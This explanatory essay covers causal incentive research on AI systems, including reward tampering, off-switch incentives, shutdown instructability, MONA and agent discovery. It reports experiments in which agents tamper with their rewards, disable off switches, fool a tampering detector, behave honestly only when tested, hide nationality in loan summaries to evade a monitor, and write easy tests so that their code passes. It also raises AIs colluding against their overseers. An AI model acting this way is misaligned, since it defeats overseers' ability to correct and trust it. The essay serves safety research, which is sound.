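The chance of a click is 0.7 with the political post and 0.5 with the apolitical one, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. The test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the political post but gives the user the opinion that an apolitical post would have left them with. The chance of a click then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

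The political post gets more clicks only because it polarises users. If posts had no effect on opinions, the apolitical post would get more clicks from users of any opinion. Opinion also has value of control, because a recommender that could polarise users directly would do so and then show them apolitical posts, raising the chance of a click to 0.8.

The five-node recommender diagram described earlier also includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. Applying the four criteria to each variable in it gives these results:

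| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| System's model of them | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Opinions after the posts | Not applicable | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Not applicable | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

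The designers want most of these incentives, since the recommender should respond to its users' interests and try to get clicks. They should worry about the instrumental control incentive on users' opinions after they see the posts, but could remove that incentive by rewarding the system for something else.

### Several decisions

Systems that learn by trial and error usually make many decisions in a row. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision criteria to them. One is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, but this hides which decision each incentive belongs to. The other is to examine one decision while holding the policies for the others fixed, although in practice those policies might adapt.

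An incentive can also depend on which policies the assessor holds fixed. In an example from Carey, an agent tries to open a lock by choosing two digits in turn, and the correct combination is 9, 9. If the agent's first digit is 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, which decides whether the lock opens. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second is, so there is no incentive. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives present under every policy for the other decisions from those present only under all, or some, of the optimal ones. If the single-decision criteria rule out an incentive, it is absent in all these versions, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

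For value of information, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved a stronger result in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, the first complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that an agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition, as does one that forgets only things that no longer matter.

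The assessor deletes one useless information link at a time until none are left. Deleting one link can make another useless, but the final diagram is the same whatever the order. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the deleted links have no value, and van Merwijk and colleagues later showed that every remaining link from an ordinary variable has value in some model.

The coin-toss construction from the single-decision proof doesn't work here. Suppose an agent observes a coin at one decision and passes a message to a later decision, and the utility is 1 if the later decision matches the coin. If the agent can also observe the coin at the later decision, it can ignore the message, so observing the coin at the first decision has no value.

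Van Merwijk and colleagues solved this by adding a second task to the later decision, one the agent can be sure of completing only if it passes the message on. There are two hidden bits, and the first decision determines which one the agent sees when it makes the later decision. The agent then earns one point for naming a bit and stating its value correctly. It can be sure of this point only if it names the bit it saw, which reveals the first decision. It earns another point if the first decision matched the coin, so it can be sure of both points only if it observes the coin when making the first decision. For longer sequences, the proof builds a tree of such tasks and works backwards from the last decision.

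They applied the criterion to a model in which a person repeatedly gives orders to an AI system whose reward depends on facts it can't see. The orders can have value of information, which supports an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from them.

The result does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If two decisions jointly determine a utility, the agent can choose the best pair in advance, so it does not need to observe the earlier decision when making the later one, even though the diagram may suggest that it does.

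It also leaves out insoluble diagrams. In a simple example, the agent sees a coin when making its first decision, sees only that decision when making its second, and earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The first decision can signal how the coin landed, but the best response to a 1 depends on whether the agent uses 1 to mean heads or tails. The agent therefore has to choose the rules for both decisions together.

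Sanghack Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion in 2020 that can rule out value of information in diagrams like these, but nobody knew whether it was complete. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, proved that one of the criterion's conditions is necessary. They showed that if every decision in a diagram can affect the outcome, every observation carries some extra information about the outcome, and this condition fails throughout, then each observation is valuable in at least one model.

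One obstacle was that another decision might have access to the same clues, compute the answer from them and transmit it, leaving the original observation with no value. Carey and colleagues prevented this by making the hidden answer too long for the other decision to transmit. They could not prove that the criterion's remaining conditions are necessary, and they presented diagrams where it is hard to establish whether an observation can have value. These diagrams might eventually show that the criterion is incomplete.

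The question still seems to be open. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for an observation to be redundant. It would probably have included a complete criterion if Lee, who worked on both the 2020 criterion and the 2024 paper, had known of one. No other paper is known to have settled the question by December 2026.

PyCID, the group's Python library, automates much of this analysis. The user lists the arrows and says which variables are decisions and utilities, and the library finds the useless links and reports which variables can have each incentive. If the user also supplies the probabilities, it can find an optimal policy and calculate expected utilities, as in the recommender example. Van Merwijk and colleagues added their criterion for diagrams with several decisions to the library. The user still has to choose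 the variables and arrows, which requires most of the difficult judgements.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

An incentive that the criteria rule out is absent from every model with that diagram, while one they allow is present in at least one such model, which may be very different from the real system. Carey notes that nobody has established how often a possible incentive is actually present. He suggests that it might be present in almost all models, just as variables connected by an open path are dependent in almost all models, but this would need a proof.

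The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. The recommender's diagram would be the same if polarisation raised the chance of a click by 0.001 instead of 0.3. Even the full definition of an instrumental control incentive can mislead about what a system will do. Suppose polarisation adds only 0.05. The apolitical post then has a 0.5 chance of a click and the political post 0.45, so the optimal recommender polarises nobody. But if it showed the apolitical post to a user with the opinion that a political post would have produced, the chance of a click would be 0.55, which differs from 0.5, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The incentive means that opinions affect the system's success, and the assessor needs numbers to find out whether the system would do better by changing them.

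An assessor who isn't sure whether one variable affects another should include the arrow to be safe, but extra arrows between ordinary variables can only add possible incentives, never remove them. In a diagram where nearly everything is connected, the criteria would rule out very few incentives. They are most informative when someone knows that particular influences are absent but doesn't know how strong the others are. Carey points out that with enough experimental data, it may be better to measure properties such as fairness directly.

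### Counterfactuals and data

An instrumental control incentive is also hard to measure. The 0.4 in the recommender example comes from an invented formula. A real company could never observe this figure directly, because it is one of the "cross-world" quantities mentioned earlier.

As a substitute, the company might use people who saw political posts without becoming polarised. But this works only if nothing outside the diagram affects both opinions and clicks. An election campaign, for example, could make people more polarised and more likely to click on political posts. The group's models exclude such cases by assuming the noise terms are independent, but data on posts, opinions and clicks can't fully confirm that assumption.

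Some progress is possible with stronger assumptions. Carey cites Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour over many interactions. Under their assumptions, this lets them estimate what users would have clicked on if the system had not influenced them.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

All four definitions describe optimal policies, and a trained system's policy may not be optimal. Even if it is, ruling out a response incentive on gender shows only that some optimal policy ignores gender. Another optimal policy might use gender to choose between two equally good predictions. The instrumental control criterion gives a stronger guarantee, because if no path runs from the decision to utility through a variable, the decision can't affect utility through that variable under any policy. The system could still change the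 variable as a side effect.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a more basic objection to reasoning from reward to behaviour in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner argued that this doesn't necessarily produce a system that has reward as its goal, or even one that represents reward at all. Suppose a recommender gets clicks by showing football posts to football fans. Training makes it more likely to do this again, and might produce a system that matches posts to interests without searching for other ways to get clicks. If that system never happened to polarise anyone during training, it would never be rewarded for it, and an incentive that is obvious from the diagram might not affect its behaviour.

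The group's analysis can apply even if the system doesn't want reward. A recommender that tries many posts on many users will sometimes polarise people by accident. If this leads to more clicks, training will reinforce it, whether or not anything inside the system represents clicks or opinions. The simulated recommender described earlier learned to polarise its users in roughly this way, using a simple learning algorithm. In 2020, Carey and colleagues wrote that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it achieve its goals.

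This reply is convincing for strategies that a system can stumble on and gradually improve, such as posts that make users a little more predictable. It is weaker for strategies that bring no reward until they are complete, such as disabling a shutdown mechanism in several steps. A system that has never done this in training would have to work out that it would be useful and also care about the result. Whether it cares depends on the goals it acquired in training, which a diagram with the training reward as its utility doesn't show. The results also depend on whether the assessor has correctly identified which parts of the system are agents.

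## Redesigning a system to remove an unwanted incentive

A designer who finds an unwanted incentive can change what the system observes, what its training rewards, or how people's feedback reaches it.

The easiest change is usually to remove an input, which cuts an information link. As with the grade predictor, the system loses any useful information the input carried, and the designer has to check that no other input can serve as a proxy for the removed one.

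Hiding the user from the recommender wouldn't remove its incentive to influence the user's opinions, though, because the path from posts through opinions to clicks contains no information link. In the worked example, the recommender observed nothing about the user and still chose the political post. Without its model of the user, a real recommender would be worse at suiting people's interests and could still gain by polarising them.

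The designer could change the objective instead. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. The user's opinions after seeing the posts then have no effect on the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change them. The designer needs an accurate model of the user and must keep it fixed while the system uses it. If users change their minds for other reasons, the recommender will keep catering to their old opinions until someone updates the model.

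### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method. They apply it to "delicate" state, meaning any part of the environment that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, since a designer may be unable to rank them or have no right to. The method trains the system as if its actions had no effect on beliefs, rather than rewarding it for producing the right ones.

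1. Draw the causal diagram and mark the delicate variables, Z.
2. Delete the arrows through which the system's actions reach Z. In the recommender, this is the arrow from posts to opinions.
3. Choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and estimate $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the value Z would have if the system took it.
4. Score each possible action a by the utility it would bring if Z had its default value, which is the nested counterfactual $U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}$.
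5. Train the system to maximise this score.

If the system acts repeatedly, the designer also has to assume a policy for its later actions. In the edited diagram, no path leads from the action through Z to the score, so by the graphical criterion the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The system can still observe Z and respond to it.

In the invented recommender, let the default be the apolitical post, which leaves the user unpolarised.

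| Post | Real chance of a click | Chance with opinion held at its natural state |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The redesigned recommender picks the apolitical post, and real clicks fall from 0.7 to 0.5 because the company loses the clicks that came from polarising people. The recommender would also pick the apolitical post if the political post were the default, since the scores would then be 0.8 for the apolitical post and 0.7 for the political one.

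But the redesigned system can still polarise the user as a side effect. Suppose the extra 0.1 goes to political posts instead of apolitical ones. With opinion held unpolarised, the political post now scores 0.5 and the apolitical one 0.4, so the system shows the political post, which polarises the user. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, although one bad case is enough to show that it isn't.

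The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way, but if the person is already in the river, it takes the short way. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

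The larger experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking made users more likely to return, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty with good service. They ran each version for 2,000 steps and repeated it 100 times.

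They compared three ways of estimating the default: simulating a policy that recommends at random, predicting how interests normally develop, and freezing interests at their starting values. All three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though simulating the random policy reduced it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

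Users' interests still drifted, because even random recommendations changed what users liked in this simulation. Accurate recommendations changed it faster because they showed people the same topics more often. However, the experiment shows that the incentive caused some of the drift in this simulation.

To use the method outside a simulation, designers need a causal diagram and a way to measure the delicate state, and they must decide what counts as delicate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't generally identify the quantity the method maximises, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions. A poor estimate of that quantity makes the system worse at its task, but it doesn't bring the incentive back as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action.

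### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses systems that could interfere with the process that produces their reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function usually takes in information about the world and outputs a number. A system could raise that number by altering the program, altering the feedback that trains it, or giving it false information.

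One example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Meeting the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

To prevent this, the agent can evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in place at time t and $S_t$ is the state of the world, an agent choosing at time k replaces the first sum below with the second:

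$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Switching the tiles no longer improves the total. But if the agent takes into account that a different reward function would change its later behaviour, it now has a reason to keep its current function, even a wrong one. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks.

The remedy is to make the agent plan as though it will always follow its current reward function, even though it won't. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent goes on to gather diamonds. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function itself. One drawback is that the agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for likely changes to it.

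A designer could instead treat the user's true wishes as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about them. Falsifying the evidence wouldn't change the fact, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an incentive to learn more can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

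These remedies don't stop the agent from feeding false input to a reward function that it leaves intact. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover part of its camera's view with pictures of diamonds, and the reward function counts them as real. One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has learned to predict what it will see later needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so the pictures needn't change its beliefs about where those diamonds are.

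This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could gain by entering states that the function misinterprets. The agent also has to ignore the benefits of altering its own predictive model, for the same reason that it has to ignore the benefits of altering its reward function. Another option is to give the reward function a complete record of the agent's actions and observations, so it can withhold reward after tampering. In principle this always works when some fixed sequence of behaviour performs the task, but a designer who could specify that sequence would have little need to train the agent.

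### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues left their designs as principles for others to test. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a related remedy on neural networks, which changes how feedback is collected. A supervisor rates how good each action is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent is trained to maximise the rating for each action separately.

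Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. An ordinary system presses it, receives the rating for pressing it plus 10, and learns to press it again. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Pressing the button still adds 10, but to the rating of whichever action the system asked about, so on average the extra 10 doesn't favor pressing the button.

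The proof for policy gradients, a method that makes highly rated actions more likely, takes one line. Let k be the action the system asks about, δ(k) its true rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k)]$$

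The expectations separate because the system chose the two actions independently. The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. The average update is therefore the same as without tampering. The proof fails if an action can raise its own ratings more than those of other actions.

In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a three-dimensional world where two movable blocks stored its feedback. The distance between them represented the rating, so the agent could change the rating by pushing the blocks. Each figure for the approval methods is an average over two training runs.

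| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

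Most of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling tampered with the blocks when they came across them while collecting apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks in about 6% of episodes even when it gains nothing from it.

The detector's results show the risk of relying on penalties. It ended 98% of episodes when the researchers tried it on an ordinary agent that it had not been trained against. But an agent trained with the detector in place learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

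The supervisor in this experiment was a program whose ratings came from an agent trained on the true rewards. People would find the job harder because they would have to rate actions that the system didn't take, without seeing what those actions would have led to. The agents also needed roughly 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could supervise. Uesato and colleagues suggest that methods that learn from less feedback could help.

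### When people override the system

People may also need to stop or correct a system while it is learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the effect of this depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate how much total reward will follow from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state s′:

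$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } R + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the system gets to take it. Standard SARSA uses the action the system takes, even when a person has forced that action on the system.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A robot can earn 10 by going down a corridor, but half the time a supervisor stops it there and it earns nothing. Disabling the off switch first would cost 1. SARSA learns that the corridor is worth 5 with the switch working and that disabling the switch would bring 9, so it disables the switch. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, as if nobody would intervene, and leaves the switch alone. (The discount is left out for simplicity.)

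Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody overrode its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual SARSA, their variant of SARSA, does the same because it uses the action its policy would have chosen instead of the one actually taken. In their experiments on a small grid, agents trained with Q-learning or virtual SARSA left the off switch alone, while those trained with standard SARSA disabled it.

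The same disregard for changes to a system's actions is harmful when those changes impair the system. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random, and Q-learning drank it while SARSA didn't. A designer can correct this by recording the action the agent intended and treating the random moves as part of the environment, but has to decide in advance which changes the agent should plan for.

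A further experiment gave agents a flawed reward that they could exploit in a simulation or in reality. Completing the real task honestly earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation and imposed a penalty of 3 if the agent cheated there. Q-learning tried to cheat in both places, and the supervisor caught it. SARSA stayed in the simulation and cheated there. An evolutionary method, which tries whole policies and keeps whatever scores best, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 runs.

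Q-learning and virtual SARSA earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The guarantees cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. They are a reason to examine how a larger system learns from interventions, but they don't establish that it will ignore them.

### When an overseer can rely on shutdown

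A system that leaves its off switch alone could still mislead the person who decides when to use it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out what else an overseer needs. They consider a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could persuade someone not to end the conversation, or could open a new window after being told to stop.

Let H = 0 mean that the person requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and anything it has set running shut down, and U the person's utility, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

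- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if the person asks, or $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be better off with the system off.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the person below the neutral level on average, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Together these guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero. Take any situation the person might observe. If shutdown would be better for them, vigilance means that they request it and obedience means that they get it, so their utility is what shutdown gives. If shutdown would not be better, letting the system continue is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as under shutdown in every situation, and so also on average:

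$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0$$

Caution is necessary because a system could make itself indispensable. Suppose it runs a hospital's equipment so badly that patients lose 5 units of utility while it is on, but has arranged for them to lose 10 if it is turned off. A vigilant overseer would leave it on and never ask it to stop, even if it would obey.

The guarantee covers average outcomes, so particular people can still come to harm. It also permits some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The person is better off overall, so a vigilant overseer doesn't need to turn the system off.

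A system could also protect people by working out when they would want it to shut down, without listening to their instructions. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment and prove that, combined with caution, it gives the same guarantee. But such a system may keep overruling someone whose values have changed and who now wants it to obey. An obedient system doesn't have this problem if its overseer stays vigilant after their values change.

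Building a system that meets the conditions is much harder. Training it with a path-specific objective, as if it couldn't affect the shutdown request, removes its incentive to influence the request but doesn't ensure that the person learns what they need to know to make it. Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward subject to all three conditions, but vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility. If designers knew that utility, they could train the system to maximise it directly. In practice they would need approximations, such as having other AI systems point out flaws in a plan, or penalising actions that are hard to reverse.

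### MONA

Google DeepMind tried a related approach on language models in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses cases in which a system earns a high reward in an unwanted way by taking several steps that work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps for later rewards, so it can reinforce such a plan even if no overseer understands it.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It gives each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Training maximises the left-hand expression below at each step i, instead of the right-hand one:

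$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better code, judged by separate tests it hadn't written. The result held across ten runs of each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for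 training to improve it.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then used the tone to make its decision. It received close to zero penalties from the monitor. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA system did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect its performance.

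The third experiment took place in a grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent planned. When the overseer's judgement was poor, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but if it planned too far ahead, it cheated again.

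The MONA paper explicitly uses the working group's incentive analysis for a small part of its argument. It applies the criterion from *Agent Incentives* to causal influence diagrams of ordinary training and MONA. Under ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to a later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current step, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on later states. The proof takes a few lines. Farquhar and colleagues thank Everitt for discussing how to apply the framework, and they describe the *Agent Incentives* recommender redesign as a special case of MONA. But they trace the idea of training on approval to Paul Christiano's 2014 work, and the experiments don't depend on the diagrams.

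The diagrams make it easier to see one way the method can fail. If approval depends on what happens after the action, a path again runs from the action through later states to its reward. The researchers tested this in the loan experiment by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, which then served as approval for the summary. The system again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without waiting to see whether it works.

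This limits what a MONA system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also doesn't address single-step cheating, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests, and it leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. In 2025 the researchers advised developers to use better monitoring for the systems of the time, and to keep MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

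## Finding the agents in a system by experiment

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised an example in which a reasonable-looking influence diagram leads to the wrong conclusion. The system is an actor-critic learner, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. The chosen action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The critic then improves its estimate by comparing it with the reward.

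People use actor-critic learners because they learn to bring about states with high reward. A diagram that treats the actor as machinery and the critic as the only decision-maker doesn't capture this. Let Q be the critic's estimates for all the actions, A the action, S the resulting state and R the reward. The critic's estimate for the chosen action is Y = Q(A), and its utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate is exactly right. In this diagram, Q affects W only through Y. S and R aren't on this path, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either of them.

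Christiano therefore questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable. The criterion had given the correct answer for the diagram, but the diagram left out an agent. *Discovering Agents*, published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023, proposed a way to find agents by experiment, so that an assessor wouldn't have to guess where they are.

### A causal definition of agents

The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

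The causal definition of an agent builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining something's behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if such explanations are useful. Usefulness is hard to test, so the causal definition instead depends on whether the system's behaviour changes when the reason for it changes, which an experiment could settle.

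Laurent Orseau and two colleagues had proposed a different test in 2018. It counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of an objective. For example, a full list of a chess program's moves would be very long, but most of them follow from the fact that it plays to win. *Discovering Agents* raises two problems with this test. If a system only chooses between left and right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no objective can shorten it further. The test is also based only on a system's actual behaviour, so it may count the rock as an agent, since an agent that wanted to block the pipe would behave the same way.

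The causal test avoids both problems, but it is harder to carry out than compression, which needs only a record of the system's behaviour. For the causal test, someone has to change how the world works and give the system a chance to respond.

### Mechanism variables and causal games

The paper's main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it may slip and end up on the other side. Its utility (U) is 1 if there is cheese at its new position (X) and 0 otherwise. The influence diagram is the chain D → X → U.

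A mechanism variable describes how another variable depends on its causes. Each variable in the chain has one, written with a tilde: $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, and $\tilde{U}$ is the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mechanised causal graph includes the mechanism variables and the influences among them. For example, an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ means that the mouse would follow a different policy if the ice were more or less slippery.

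Causality researchers often assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. For instance, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. This assumption fails when the system contains an agent, because an agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that matter to its goals. Methods that rely on the assumption may therefore give wrong results on data from people or from AI systems that are still learning.

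The group had developed these graphs in its work on games. In *Reasoning about causality in games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extended causal influence diagrams to causal games, which have several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Agents' best policies can depend on each other, so the arrows between mechanism variables can form loops, although the arrows between ordinary variables still can't. A mechanised game also needs an assumption about how the agents choose. If each does the best it can given what the others do, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and a game may have more than one.

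In a game, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether it comes before or after the agents choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university, and a firm whose hiring system observes that decision but not whether the worker is hard-working. If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system keeps its old policy, and the worker's expected utility could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on that policy.

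Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows about it. A degree is no longer evidence of hard work, so the firm's best policy is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. In a mechanised graph, the first intervention changes an ordinary variable (the worker's decision) and the second changes a mechanism variable (the worker's policy). *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea to interventions that only some agents know about, and shows how to break down any intervention into four basic kinds of operation.

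Mechanised graphs can also distinguish theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, let the prediction depend on the player's policy and describe three theories by what they do to the graph:

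- Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision. This doesn't affect the prediction, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.
- Evidential decision theory treats the decision as evidence about the prediction. It recommends taking only the closed box, which is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for both.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy, which changes the decision and the prediction together. It also recommends taking only the closed box.

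If both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory recommends taking both, because the player can already see what is in them, but functional decision theory still recommends taking one. MacDermott and colleagues think such differences could matter for AI safety. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, and systems that share the same code might decide to cooperate against their overseers instead.

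### Running the algorithms on the mouse

Suppose the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If q falls to 0.1, the two figures swap and it should go left. It should also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

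An experimenter has to make these changes so that the mouse can learn about them, for example by putting it in the squares repeatedly. Changing the cheese's usual location in every round is an intervention on $\tilde{U}$, and the mouse can adapt to it. The mouse can't adapt to a change made in a single round after it has finished learning, which is an intervention on an ordinary variable. Measuring the mouse's policy also takes many rounds, because the experimenter has to wait until its behaviour settles.

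To find the arrows, the first algorithm takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. It finds the chain D → X → U and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also finds two arrows between mechanisms, $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$, because the best policy depends on both the ice and the cheese. It finds no arrows in the opposite direction, because changing the mouse's habits doesn't alter the ice or move the cheese.

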